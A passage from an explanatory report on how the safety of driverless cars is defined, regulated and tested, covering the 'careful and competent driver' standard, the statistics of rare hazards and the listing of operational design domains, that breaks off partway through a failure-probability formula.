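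Human drivers are usually judged in law under a duty of care instead, by whether they took reasonable care in the situation at hand. Someone who runs down a child on a crossing can't use 30 years of safe driving as a defence, and a driver who had no chance to avoid a collision may have done nothing wrong. The same event can therefore be acceptable under one of the two standards and unacceptable under the other. For example, Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus incidents covered by its recall, so they add nothing to its crash statistics, but a careful driver would have stayed stopped each time.

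Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that safety engineers' usual definition, which centres on reducing the risk from identified hazards, is too narrow once no human is driving. They want the definition to include legal and ethical constraints as well. In their view, a good average safety record is necessary, but it does not excuse negligent driving or shifting risk onto people who are already vulnerable. This is the stronger position because a regulator can apply both tests, requiring a low crash rate and still acting against a car that drives carelessly around children.

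### What regulators have decided

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at ensuring that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and that they make Britain's roads safer overall. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) notes that the Act defines travelling safely as travelling "to an acceptably safe standard" but does not define safety or risk.

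The Department for Transport published a draft of the principles on 17 June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026). Britain's law commissions had earlier suggested that the standard could be a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or anything safer than the average driver. The department chose the first. It considers this a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who drive drunk, distracted or carelessly. When an earlier government proposed the same standard, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet this one.

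The department also considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out. For some time, trials in Britain will be too small to give statistically reliable results, and collision records are unreliable in some areas. The government also has to decide whether to authorise the cars before they are on the road, but collisions become known only afterwards. The department cites Waymo's research, which reported 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, but cautions that this describes one company's cars in the United States.

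The draft lists ten principles of behaviour instead of setting a number. A vehicle should, for example, obey traffic law, adapt to the weather and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. Under the principle on hazards, it should take "safe, timely and contextually appropriate action". The developer still has to work out what is appropriate in each context, which was the original problem. Members of the public in workshops for the department often found "careful and competent" ambiguous too. The Dutch vehicle authority has tried to be more concrete by defining a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. That gives an assessor a driver to compare the car with, but does not specify what the car should do. The British consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on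 safety principles for automated vehicles*.

International rules take a similar approach. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. Under these rules, an automated vehicle should be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but there is no single performance figure it has to meet. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), written when the rules were still a draft, explains that they rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use.

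The forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements. Under the older one, from 1958, countries that apply the rules accept each other's approvals without further checks. The United States, Canada and China have not joined that agreement. A UN official expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

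"Careful and competent" works reasonably well as a standard for people. A driver uses judgement at the time, and if something goes wrong, a court decides afterwards whether that judgement was reasonable. A developer has to turn the same phrase into software before any court has considered the situation. For a new kind of case, an authoritative answer about acceptable behaviour may not exist yet.

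### Can a partial specification be enough?

No complex machine has a complete specification, and many are safe anyway. A developer could reasonably argue that a car needs precise requirements only for its most dangerous functions, plus a restricted area in which to drive. Burton and colleagues describe companies that limit cars to motorways in good weather, or to city districts with detailed maps. These restrictions make D much easier to write but make the car less useful. Judgement is still needed, because a mapped district still has children, roadworks and parked vans.

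In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), Hu and colleagues suggest a way to specify part of the perception system. If changing a picture doesn't affect what people recognise in it, the change shouldn't affect what the model recognises either. Suppose people find the pedestrian in 98 per cent of clear pictures and 98 per cent of pictures with light fog, but only 70 per cent with thick fog. A model that drops from 97 per cent to 85 per cent in light fog fails the requirement. A similar drop in thick fog might be allowed, because people do worse there too. Testers can check this without defining "pedestrian", because they use human answers instead of a definition.

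That improves on "detect pedestrians", but it concerns changes in how things look. A model could recognise a stop sign in fog as well as any person and still fail to account for the worker holding it. Human sight is also a questionable limit for a car whose radar can detect objects that a driver would miss in the dark.

Perception contracts tie the requirement to what the car does with the information. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, describe a contract as a set of permitted readings for each true state of the world. Write x for the true state, such as the real gap to the car ahead, e for the environment, such as fog, h(x, e) for the reading that the perception system produces, and M(x) for the permitted readings. The contract has to pass two tests. The first, conformance, is that

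h(x, e) ∈ M(x)

for every environment under consideration, which means that the actual reading is always a permitted one. The second, correctness, is that the car stays safe whichever permitted reading its controller receives.

Suppose a car starts to brake when it reads a gap of 25 metres, and it needs a real gap of at least 20 metres to brake safely. If the contract permits errors of up to 10 per cent, the real gap could be as small as 22.7 metres, which is safe. If it permits errors of up to 30 per cent, the real gap could be only 19.2 metres, and the contract fails the correctness test. But if the car started braking at a reading of 30 metres, a 30 per cent error would leave 23.1 metres, which is acceptable. The required accuracy of perception therefore depends on how the car drives, as it did for the pedestrian detector, and here an engineer can calculate it.

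A moving car has only a reading of the gap, so Miao and colleagues use the reading to calculate the range in which the true gap could lie. With the 10 per cent contract, a reading of 25 metres means a true gap of between 22.7 and 27.8 metres, and the car acts on the most dangerous value in that range. In their experiments, a second model learned these ranges from data. They tested the method on 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which the uncorrected system had behaved unsafely. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them (73 per cent), and the corrected scenarios took an average of 2.8 per cent longer to complete.

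This is good evidence that a partial specification can prevent many failures of a known kind with few drawbacks, but weaker evidence that partial specifications suffice. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to learned ranges that did not always contain the true state, so the guarantee failed at the step they had to estimate from data. The method also relies on experts to name the environmental factors that matter most. If they list rain and fog but leave out low sun on a wet road, the contract guarantees nothing about the camera's output in those conditions.

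## Why do rare cases take so much of the work?

An expert listing driving conditions could leave out many, such as low sun on a wet road. Developers of driverless cars often describe dealing with such omissions as the largest part of their work. They speak from experience and cite no hours or budgets, so the exact share is uncertain. A large share is plausible, though, because the rarer a hazard is, the further a fleet has to drive to encounter it, and then further still to show that a fix worked.

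### What developers say about the effort

Yushi Wang, a machine-learning engineer at the data-labelling company Scale AI, said in *Q&A* (Scheier, 2022) that "the last 1% takes 99% of the time". He meant situations that make up 1 per cent of driving time or less, such as crowded junctions, odd building sites and a truck carrying another truck. Wang had first-hand experience of the problem from working for the car developers Zoox and Tesla, but his employer sells the kind of data he recommended collecting.

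He worries about small percentages because of the size of a fleet. If a million cars each meet ten red lights a day and handle 99.9 per cent of them correctly, they still get 10,000 wrong every day.

Engineers often count reliability in nines: 90 per cent is one nine, 99 per cent is two, and 99.9 per cent is three. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on self-driving at Tesla, described progress as a "march of nines" in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Superagent (2025), a software company's blog, quotes him as saying "Every single nine is the same amount of work," but then explains that each nine takes as much work as all the earlier ones combined. For a system that needs seven nines, 71 per cent of the work comes after the 99 per cent mark by Karpathy's account, and 97 per cent by the blog's.

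Daniel Rosenband, who leads Waymo's work on computing hardware, gave a keynote in 2026 at Hot Chips, a conference on processor design. According to ASCII.jp's *Teslaの「カメラ単体」を否定する理由 Waymoが明かした自動運転の壁と自社製プロセッサー* (2026), he described what AI-controlled machines can do today as the first 1 per cent and said the product itself lies in the remaining 99. He added that doing more of the same does not produce another nine. He thinks a car with only cameras may do well early on and then struggle to get from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, so Waymo also uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. He was defending his company's design, but if each nine needs a new sensor or method, the effort spent on earlier nines is a poor guide to how much the next will take.

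Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) comes closest to describing how work is divided between engineers and software. Waymo built an AI "critic" that looks for poor driving in the millions of miles its cars cover each week, which leaves its engineers free to concentrate on the most complex edge cases. That would explain why engineers feel that rare cases take up all their time, since software does the routine checking and they work on whatever is left, however small its share of the total cost.

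All of this is testimony, mostly from people whose companies had something to sell, and none of it divides hours, staff or spending between common and rare cases. Koopman writes that companies spent a few tens of billions of dollars before realising that they could not catch every edge case, but that total covers everything they built. A breakdown would be hard to define anyway, because the same labelling teams, test tracks and computers serve both kinds of case. The share spent on rare cases also depends on when a company stops, since one that was satisfied with 99 per cent would spend nothing on the last 1 per cent.

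### How far must a car drive to show that something is rare?

Suppose a car has one hazardous failure per 1,000 miles on average. Its chance of driving one mile without a failure is 0.999, so its chance of driving 1,000 miles without one is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37 per cent. A clean 1,000 miles is therefore weak evidence that the car fails less often than that. The chance of a clean 3,000 miles is only 5 per cent, so a tester who sees one can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below one per 1,000 miles.

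The same reasoning works for any rate. Write r for the failure rate per mile and n for the number of miles without a failure. The tester needs

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn) = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/r.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied this to deaths on American roads. The rate in their data was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years.

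The required distance changes with the human fatality rate. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the 2024 rate at 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, which would require 252 million miles. For 2025, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10, which would require 273 million. Counting deaths rather than fatal crashes slightly understates the distance, as the blog Driverless Future points out, because one crash can kill several people. In its figures, 32,166 fatal crashes caused 35,091 deaths. A developer who counted fatal crashes would need almost 300 million miles.

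When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years. They expected existing fleets to need tens or hundreds of years to demonstrate their safety. Waymo now reports more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, about 200 times as many, so for this calculation their estimate is out of date.

But the 3/r formula applies only if the fleet covers the distance without a death. Kalra and Paddock also give a version that allows for deaths. With one death, a fleet needs about 431 million miles to support the same claim, and with two it needs about 572 million. These figures also rest on a national average, which is a poor match for a fleet of city taxis.

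The formula also holds only if the car stays the same, as Simon Burton, then at the car-parts maker Bosch, pointed out in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020). He used German crash statistics to set a target of one collision per 3.85 million kilometres, which requires 11.6 million kilometres without a collision. Every change to the software or its surroundings would restart the count. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported for Waymo in 2025, a single unchanged version would need more than two and a half years to reach 273 million miles, and no developer would wait that long to release an improvement. Miles on older versions surely count for something, but the formula can't be used to work out how much.

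A record with no deaths only sets an upper limit on the death rate, and measuring the rate takes far more driving. Chance makes a count of rare events vary by roughly its square root, so a count of 96 deaths could easily be about 20 per cent too high or too low. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a death rate to within 20 per cent would require 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. Kalra and Paddock recommend the bell curve only where they expect more than 30 failures, and the 275 million figure does not depend on it. The basic argument was not new in 2016. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complains that they cite neither of two similar results from aerospace that were almost 25 years older.

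The distances are manageable for more common events. Reported injuries occur 77 times per 100 million miles, so just under four million miles without one would be enough. The same rule applies to individual repairs. If a hazard turns up once in ten million miles, a developer relying on driving alone would need 30 million miles without a recurrence to show that the repair had made it rarer. Rare cases take so much work partly because ordinary driving gives almost no feedback on whether the work succeeded.

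### Why does the number of kinds matter?

A developer could still try to drive an autonomous vehicle for many miles and fix whatever goes wrong. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) calls this a "drive/fail/fix" process and warns that a heavy tail of rare surprises could keep the vehicle from ever becoming acceptably safe.

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, slides for a NASA workshop, compares two cars that start out equally dangerous. The distances here are a thousand times shorter than his. Each car mishandles a hazard once per 1,000 miles, so a million miles of testing produces about 1,000 hazardous events. Engineers then fix every kind of hazard they have seen.

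If the events come from 100 equally likely kinds, each kind turns up about ten times in the million miles. The chance of missing any particular kind is e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. After the engineers make 100 repairs, almost no hazard is left.

If the events come from 100,000 equally likely kinds, each kind occurs once in 100 million miles and has only a 1 per cent chance of appearing in the test. Nearly every event in the test is therefore of a new kind. The engineers make almost 1,000 repairs, ten times as many as before, but 99 per cent of the hazard remains, and the car now meets a hazard once per 1,010 miles.

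Real hazards presumably include some common kinds and a great many rare ones. Suppose the frequencies fall as one over the square of the rank, so that the second most common kind is a quarter as frequent as the most common, the third is a ninth as frequent, and so on. Write c for the rate of the most common kind, which makes the rate of the kind at rank k equal to c/k². After n miles, engineers have seen most kinds that occur at least once in n miles, which means those up to about rank √(cn). All the kinds beyond a given rank K add up to a rate of about c/K. The remaining hazard is therefore roughly

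c/√(cn) = √(c/n).

To cut the remaining rate of hazardous events to a tenth, the fleet has to drive a hundred times as far. The table uses a more exact calculation, which multiplies the result by 0.89, and gives the average distance between hazardous events once engineers have fixed every kind the fleet has met.

| Test miles | 100 equal kinds | 100,000 equal kinds | Frequency falling as 1/rank² |
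|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 miles | 1,000 miles | 1,000 miles |
| 10,000 | 1,100 miles | 1,000 miles | 4,600 miles |
| 1 million | 22 million miles | 1,010 miles | 46,000 miles |
| 100 million | Practically no hazard left | 2,700 miles | 460,000 miles |

Rare hazards also account for most of the repairs. With frequencies falling as 1/rank², the fleet has met about four kinds of hazard after 10,000 miles, 43 after a million and 437 after 100 million. The last step, from a million miles to 100 million, reduces the rate from one hazard in 46,000 miles to one in 460,000. It takes 90 per cent of all the repairs and 99 per cent of all the driving, but removes only about 2 per cent of the hazard that the car started with. These proportions are close to Wang's, even though the calculation treats every repair as equally difficult.

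Karpathy's claim that each nine takes the same amount of work would fit a lighter tail. If each kind of hazard were half as common as the one before it, three or four more repairs would always cut the remaining hazard tenfold, although finding them would take ten times as much driving each time. With a heavier tail, in which frequency was inversely proportional to rank to the power 1.25, the same tenfold cut would take 100,000 times as much driving.

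The effort therefore depends a lot on the shape of the tail, and the view that the tail is heavy is based more on judgement than on published counts. Koopman headed his slide "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)", and eight years later he still wrote only that the distribution "might be" too heavy to deal with. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) are more confident. In *Driving The Long Tail*, an article from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, they argue that rare scenarios are so numerous that together they dominate the risk, but they give no frequencies to support this.

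### How much has nobody seen yet?

A developer can estimate how much hazard remains without knowing what it is. The quantity to estimate is the missing mass, the total probability of all kinds of event not yet observed. The usual method is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If a fleet has recorded N events, and N₁ of them belong to kinds that have occurred exactly once, then

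missing mass ≈ N₁/N.

If one event is removed from the record at random, the remaining events will include none of its kind only if that kind occurred once. The share of events whose kind occurred once therefore estimates how often a new event will be of a kind not yet in the record.

Suppose a fleet drives a million miles and records 1,000 hazardous events, 22 of which are the only one of their kind. The estimated share of hazards that belong to unseen kinds is then 22/1,000, or 2.2 per cent. The fleet meets one hazard per 1,000 miles, so it should meet an unseen kind about once every 45,000 miles, in line with the table. If there were 100,000 equally common kinds of hazard, about 990 of the 1,000 events would be one-offs, and the estimate would be 99 per cent. With 100 equally common kinds, there would probably be no one-offs.

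A developer could publish N₁ and N without revealing how its software works. Unlike remarks about the last 1 per cent, these two numbers would show whether it was running out of new rare cases.

The estimate is weak because it depends on how engineers group events into kinds. They could file 30 events together as "person holding a stop sign". If they also recorded the weather, the light and the person's clothes, all 30 might be unique, and the estimated missing mass would rise sharply although nothing on the road had changed. The most useful rule is to group events that the same fix would address, but engineers may not know which events those are until they have tried the fix.

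The estimate also covers only events that someone noticed, so a school district without cameras on its buses would contribute none. It measures how often new kinds of event will occur but not how severe they will be, so the unseen 2.2 per cent could include most of the deaths.

### Why do models learn so little from rare cases?

A model may not learn from a rare event even if the event is recorded. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) argues that safety-critical events are so rare, and driving involves so many variables, that most driving data contain very little information about these events.

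During training, each example moves the model's parameters slightly up or down. Suppose one example in 10,000 shows a hand-held stop sign, and each of these moves a particular parameter up by one unit. The other examples are irrelevant to this parameter, but each still moves it up or down by one unit at random. In a million examples, the 100 stop-sign examples move the parameter up by 100 in total. The random changes mostly cancel out, but they typically leave a net change of about 1,000 up or down, ten times the effect of the stop-sign examples.

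If the training program ignored the ordinary examples, the total would be 100, give or take about ten. The typical error would fall from 1,000 to ten. Liu and Feng prove a general version of this result. Write p for the share of examples that are safety-critical. The variance, which is the square of the typical error, satisfies

variance using all examples ≥ (1/p) × variance using only the critical ones.

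The variance is at least 10,000 times greater when p is one in 10,000, as in the example, and at least a million times greater when p is one in a million. Liu and Feng describe this as exponential growth in rarity, but they define rarity as a logarithm, so an event ten times rarer makes the variance only ten times greater.

The proof assumes that gradients from ordinary examples average to zero but are individually about as large as those from critical examples. Liu and Feng think both assumptions are roughly true early in training. Gradients from ordinary examples might shrink later, as the model learns routine driving.

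*Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) suggests that part of the difficulty arises because many driving situations have more than one correct response. A driver behind a parked van might pull out or wait, and a recording shows only what that driver chose. Even if a model already treats both responses as reasonable, training on each recording pushes it towards the one that driver chose.

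In the stop-sign example, the useful push equals the random remainder only after 100 million training examples, when both are about 10,000. A case ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many examples. When the frequencies of cases fall as 1/rank², Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua find that the error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the amount of data, so cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as much data. The drive-and-fix calculation required only a hundred times as much driving for the same gain, because it assumed that engineers could fix a problem after seeing it once.

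They derived this for a small network on artificial data, in which 90 per cent of the examples belong to a single ambiguous type. The result shows that ambiguity and rarity alone can make learning slow, but it does not predict how slowly a real car's software would learn. Mobileye also uses the argument to promote its own alternative to collecting more data.

Both analyses assume that training uses common and rare examples in their natural proportions, but developers can change those proportions. Wang described a company whose cars sometimes mistook a shadow at a motorway exit for the painted line at the road's edge, which caused accidents. The company searched its recordings for exits with similar lighting and trained on those. Liu and Feng's theorem explains why this helps, but it also shows that simpler remedies have limits. They report that standard methods for rebalancing training data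 work for imbalances of up to about 1,000 to one, while the imbalance for safety-critical perception often exceeds a million to one.

Wang said that the industry has plenty of data but no good way to find the edge cases in it. The search also gets harder as cars get safer, because they produce fewer dangerous events to learn from.

Liu and Feng consider the shape of the tail inessential and attribute the difficulty to rarity combined with the vast number of variables in driving. Their theorem concerns learning from one rare class of events, so the shape plays no part in it. But the shape matters a great deal to a developer deciding whether to keep driving the car and fixing the hazards it meets. Koopman's two cars have the same total rate of hazards, but the process finishes after 100 repairs for one, while 1,000 repairs barely improve the other.

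### What could make the tail shorter or longer?

One repair often removes more than one kind of hazard, although the drive-and-fix calculation assumes it removes exactly one. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a model that seemed to need a visible head, torso and legs before it would recognise a person. It missed people whose feet were hidden by a car's bonnet, people in loose draped clothing and people cut off by the edge of the picture. Mobileye's tool Meteor looks for such common causes, names them and collects examples of each for training.

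Grouping hazards this way can make testing far more effective. If the 100,000 kinds of hazard fall into 1,000 groups of 100, and one repair fixes a whole group, a million miles of testing removes 63 per cent of the hazard instead of 1 per cent. With only 100 groups, it removes nearly all of it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that the long tail is "enumerable" with the right tools. That would be encouraging, but they don't report how many failures Meteor has removed or how many groups are left.

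Developers can sometimes avoid a whole set of edge cases by redefining the problem. Wang's team at one company spent months trying to detect lane markings in two-dimensional camera images and then project them into three dimensions, but the resulting lanes were still inaccurate. The team then switched to a model that predicted lanes directly in a top-down view, which removed the projection step and gave better results.

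Repairs can also fail, and a failure takes longer to notice when the hazard is rare. Koopman cites a *Wired* report from March 2026 about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end learning makes bad behavior harder to remove, though he calls this speculation. With 100 equally common kinds of hazard, the one that engineers had failed to fix would recur after about 100,000 miles, and they could try again. With 100,000 kinds, it would take about 100 million miles, and in the meantime everyone might believe the repair had worked.

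The calculation also assumes a fixed list of hazards, but the real list keeps growing. Koopman's examples of local knowledge include Halloween, the first day of school and the "Pittsburgh left", a custom in which a driver turning left goes ahead of oncoming traffic when the light changes. A fleet that moves to another city loses some of these and gains others. Suppose a fleet has reduced its rate to one hazard in 460,000 miles, and a new city adds hazards at a rate of one per million miles. The combined rate is one in about 315,000 miles. The same addition would have made no visible difference when the car was failing every 1,000 miles, so a changing world requires the most extra work once a system is already good.

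Using near misses as evidence could shorten the work, because they are more common than crashes. Burton suggests extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates the frequency of extreme events from milder ones. If a fleet had 100 near misses for every crash, and that ratio stayed constant, the fleet could gather the same evidence in a hundredth of the distance. Simulation can speed up the estimate further.

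It is hard to know whether the ratio of near misses to collisions is constant. Braking late for a pedestrian is a useful warning of a collision because both result from detecting the person too late. But a car whose software makes a wrong prediction with high confidence may not brake at all. Waymo's cars had already stopped for the school buses when the software classified them as being in the way, so a count of hard braking would have missed what happened next.

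## How are the conditions a system must handle described?

A fleet that moves to a new city faces new hazards. Before anyone can judge whether the cars are ready, the developer has to state which roads, weather and traffic they are meant for, in what is called an operational design domain (ODD). Since 2020, standards bodies have made ODDs much more precise, and software can now check many of their entries. But no method can add a condition that nobody has listed or recorded, and an ODD doesn't specify how the car should behave in the conditions it covers.

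### Standard lists of conditions

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE J3016, the standard that also sets out the levels of driving automation. *Setting AI in context* (Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues, 2022) quotes this definition, in which an ODD consists of the operating conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function". These include limits on the environment, place and time of day, and any road or traffic features that must be present or absent. At Level 5, the highest, the ODD is unlimited.

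The definition doesn't specify which conditions to list, so early authors drew up their own lists. According to *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024), NHTSA sorted conditions into six categories, while Koopman and Fratrik proposed a list that included terrain. In August 2020, BSI (2020), the UK's national standards body, announced PAS 1883 as the first taxonomy, or ordered set of categories, for specifying an ODD. PAS 1883 informed the international standard ISO 34503, and BSI (2025) has since turned it into a guide to that standard. The guide, *PAS 1883:2025 Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users.

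ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the text of ISO 34503, divides conditions into three groups. Scenery elements, such as lanes, junctions and traffic lights, stay in place. Environmental conditions include weather, lighting and data connections. Dynamic elements move, and they include the automated vehicle itself. The standard subdivides each group into finer attributes. For example, road signs can be fixed or movable.

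If a developer lists a broad attribute without further detail, the ODD includes everything under it. A developer who writes only "rainfall" is therefore claiming that the car can handle a cloudburst. A car that can cope only with light rain, which ISO defines as less than 2.5 millimetres an hour, needs a narrower entry. One attribute can also depend on another. In ISO's example, a car may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain.

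ISO separates the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the real conditions where the car will drive. It accepts that in practice no ODD will cover all of these conditions, so the car has to compare its surroundings with its ODD as it drives. If it is about to leave the ODD, it should hand over to a person, switch to a more limited way of driving, or enter a minimal risk condition, usually a safe stop.

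### Six layers of a street

Engineers also need a consistent way to describe a particular street. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) takes a model that a German research project had used for motorways and extends it to cities.

| Layer | Contents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road network and traffic guidance | Lanes, permanent signs, traffic lights |
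| 2 | Roadside structures | Buildings, trees, street lamps |
| 3 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadwork signs, a fallen tree |
| 4 | Dynamic objects | Pedestrians, parked and moving cars, a rolling ball |
| 5 | Environmental conditions | Rain, wind, an icy road |
| 6 | Digital information | The colour of a traffic light, messages between vehicles |

The layers separate what stays the same during a scenario from what changes. A tree beside the road is in layer 2, in layer 4 while it is falling, and in layer 3 once it lies across the road. A traffic light is in layer 1, but its current colour is in layer 6. An engineer can therefore keep one description of a junction and combine it with different traffic and weather, or leave out the weather when testing only the software that plans the car's path.

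### An ODD for one street

Suppose a developer wants to run a driverless shuttle along Mill Lane, an imaginary street with a primary school halfway down. A short ODD might look like this.

| Attribute | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Zone | Mill Lane, from the church to the bridge |
| Road type | Local road, two lanes, traffic on the left |
| Lane width | 2.7 to 3.2 metres |
| Speed limit | 30 km/h |
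| Signs | Fixed signs |
| Rain | None or light (under 2.5 mm an hour) |
| Light | Daylight |
| Other road users | Cars, vans, cyclists, pedestrians |

At 11 a.m. the street is almost empty. At 3.15 p.m. the school lets out, parents' cars line both kerbs, and 200 children come through the gate. Both situations meet every condition in the table, but a careful driver would treat them very differently.

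ISO 34503 has an attribute for school zones, which might have reminded the developer about the school. The attribute specifies a place but no time. However, the standard also allows conditional statements, so the developer could add a lower speed from 3 to 3.30 p.m. on school days. The new entry would still not cover the day when snow closes the school at noon.

Software can catch some omissions. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) presents an ODD template written in Pkl, a language Apple developed for configuration files. The template accepts only lane widths between 2.7 and 3.2 metres, and anyone filling it in must state which side of the road traffic uses. It can't detect that a condition such as the end of the school day is missing unless someone has added a field for it.

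Whether an unlisted condition is part of the ODD depends on how the developer reads the list. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two modes in OpenODD, a format from the standards association ASAM. Restrictive mode excludes anything unlisted from the ODD, while permissive mode includes it. The Mill Lane table lists only fixed signs, so in restrictive mode a crossing guard's stop paddle is outside the ODD, and the shuttle should not carry on as normal when the guard steps out. In permissive mode, the developer has claimed that the shuttle can handle the paddle, perhaps without having thought about it.

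Restrictive mode, which Skoglund and colleagues use, is the safer default. But it protects the children only if the shuttle detects the paddle, and it does not exclude the crowd at 3.15, because the table already permits pedestrians.

### Inferring a hazard from relations

An ontology is a formal description of the kinds of thing in some part of the world and the relations between them. It can connect the school to the clock, which an attribute list leaves as separate entries. It also contains rules, and a program called a reasoner applies the rules to the facts of a scene. For Mill Lane, two rules might be:

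- If a school is beside a road and is letting out, children are near that road.
- If children are near a road and parked cars line it, a child may step out unseen.

The reasoner infers from a map, a timetable and a row of parked cars that a child may be hidden, even though no sensor has detected one. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving*, give a similar example of a kindergarten at pick-up time. They point out that common measures of danger, such as the time left to brake, indicate a conflict only when it is already close. The kindergarten's location and the time of day are known before then.

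Westhofen and colleagues built their ontology to analyse recorded traffic during development. *Beyond Retrieval Relevance* (2026) applies such rules to scenes for a driving model that takes in images and text. A reasoner applies the rules until they produce no new conclusions, and software then describes the resulting risks to the model in plain language.

That system's vocabulary is fixed, so the reasoner can't infer a hazard from a kind of object missing from the ontology. When electric scooters arrived, for example, someone would have had to add them and write rules for how they move. An ontology saves engineers from listing every dangerous combination, but they still have to define the objects and the rules for them.

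### Ninety-five trillion combinations

Even a complete list would produce too many combinations to test. With 20 attributes and five possible values for each, the number is

5²⁰ = 95,367,431,640,625,

or about 95 trillion. A simulator that tried 1,000 combinations a second would need about 3,000 years.

Pairwise testing requires only that every pair of values appear together in at least one test. Twenty attributes form 190 pairs, and each pair of attributes has 25 combinations of values, so there are 4,750 combinations to cover. A single test sets all 20 attributes, so it covers 190 of them.

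Fifty tests are enough to cover every pair of values for 20 attributes with five values each. The construction relies on a known result that 25 tests can cover every pair for up to six such attributes. The values of each attribute are numbered from one to five, and the 20 attributes are arranged in a grid of four rows and five columns. In the first 25 tests, all the attributes in a row take the same numbered value, so the rows can be treated as four attributes. In the other 25, all the attributes in a column take the same numbered value, so the columns can be treated as five attributes. Any two attributes are in different rows or different columns, so at least one of the two sets covers all their pairs.

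This saving depends on the assumption that one or two values are enough to cause a failure. Vater and colleagues' corner case of sudden braking on a wet, busy curve combined four values. Four attributes have 625 combinations of values, so 50 tests chosen at random would have about an 8 per cent chance of including this one. Pairwise testing also assumes that one test in "light rain" represents all light rain, including light rain with the sun behind it.

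Situation coverage instead groups related factors and lists every feasible combination within each group. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) applies it to 22 factors that can degrade a car's camera. It divides them into manufacturing variation, ageing, use, environment, and interaction with other parts of the car. Each factor has two or three states. A lens scratch, for example, can be insignificant, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection.

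Combining all 22 factors freely would give about 107 million situations, while the five separate grids have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows, or 252 in total. Most of the reduction comes from keeping the grids separate, since combining them would give about 80 million rows. But a scratched lens is in the "use" grid and a sensor overwhelmed by light is in the "environment" grid, so none of the 252 rows includes both, even though a scratch can make glare worse. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of the most critical combinations across grids to future work.

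Their paper proposes the method and illustrates it with assumed expert judgements, but does not test a detector. Their source list also omits corner cases such as reflections that create ghost objects. Engineers can therefore use the grids to check whether they have considered every combination of the factors in a group, but not whether they chose the right factors or groups.

### From a safety target to a model's error rate

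A list of conditions affects a learned model only through the model's requirements and data. Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a six-stage guide to building a safety case for a learned component, covers requirements in its second stage. Performance requirements define what the model must do, and robustness requirements define the range of conditions in which it must keep doing it.

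*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how to derive a performance requirement from a safety target. Its example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Pilots remain responsible for spotting the signs, so a warning failure counts as minor. An earlier safety analysis led to a limit of two missed signs per 10,000 taxi operations.

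The camera supplies 12 images in the time available. The system confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least six of them, so it fails if the model misses the sign in seven or more. Write p for the probability that the model misses the sign in one image. If misses are independent, the probability that the system fails is

P(failure) = Σ (12 choose i) pⁱ(1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12,

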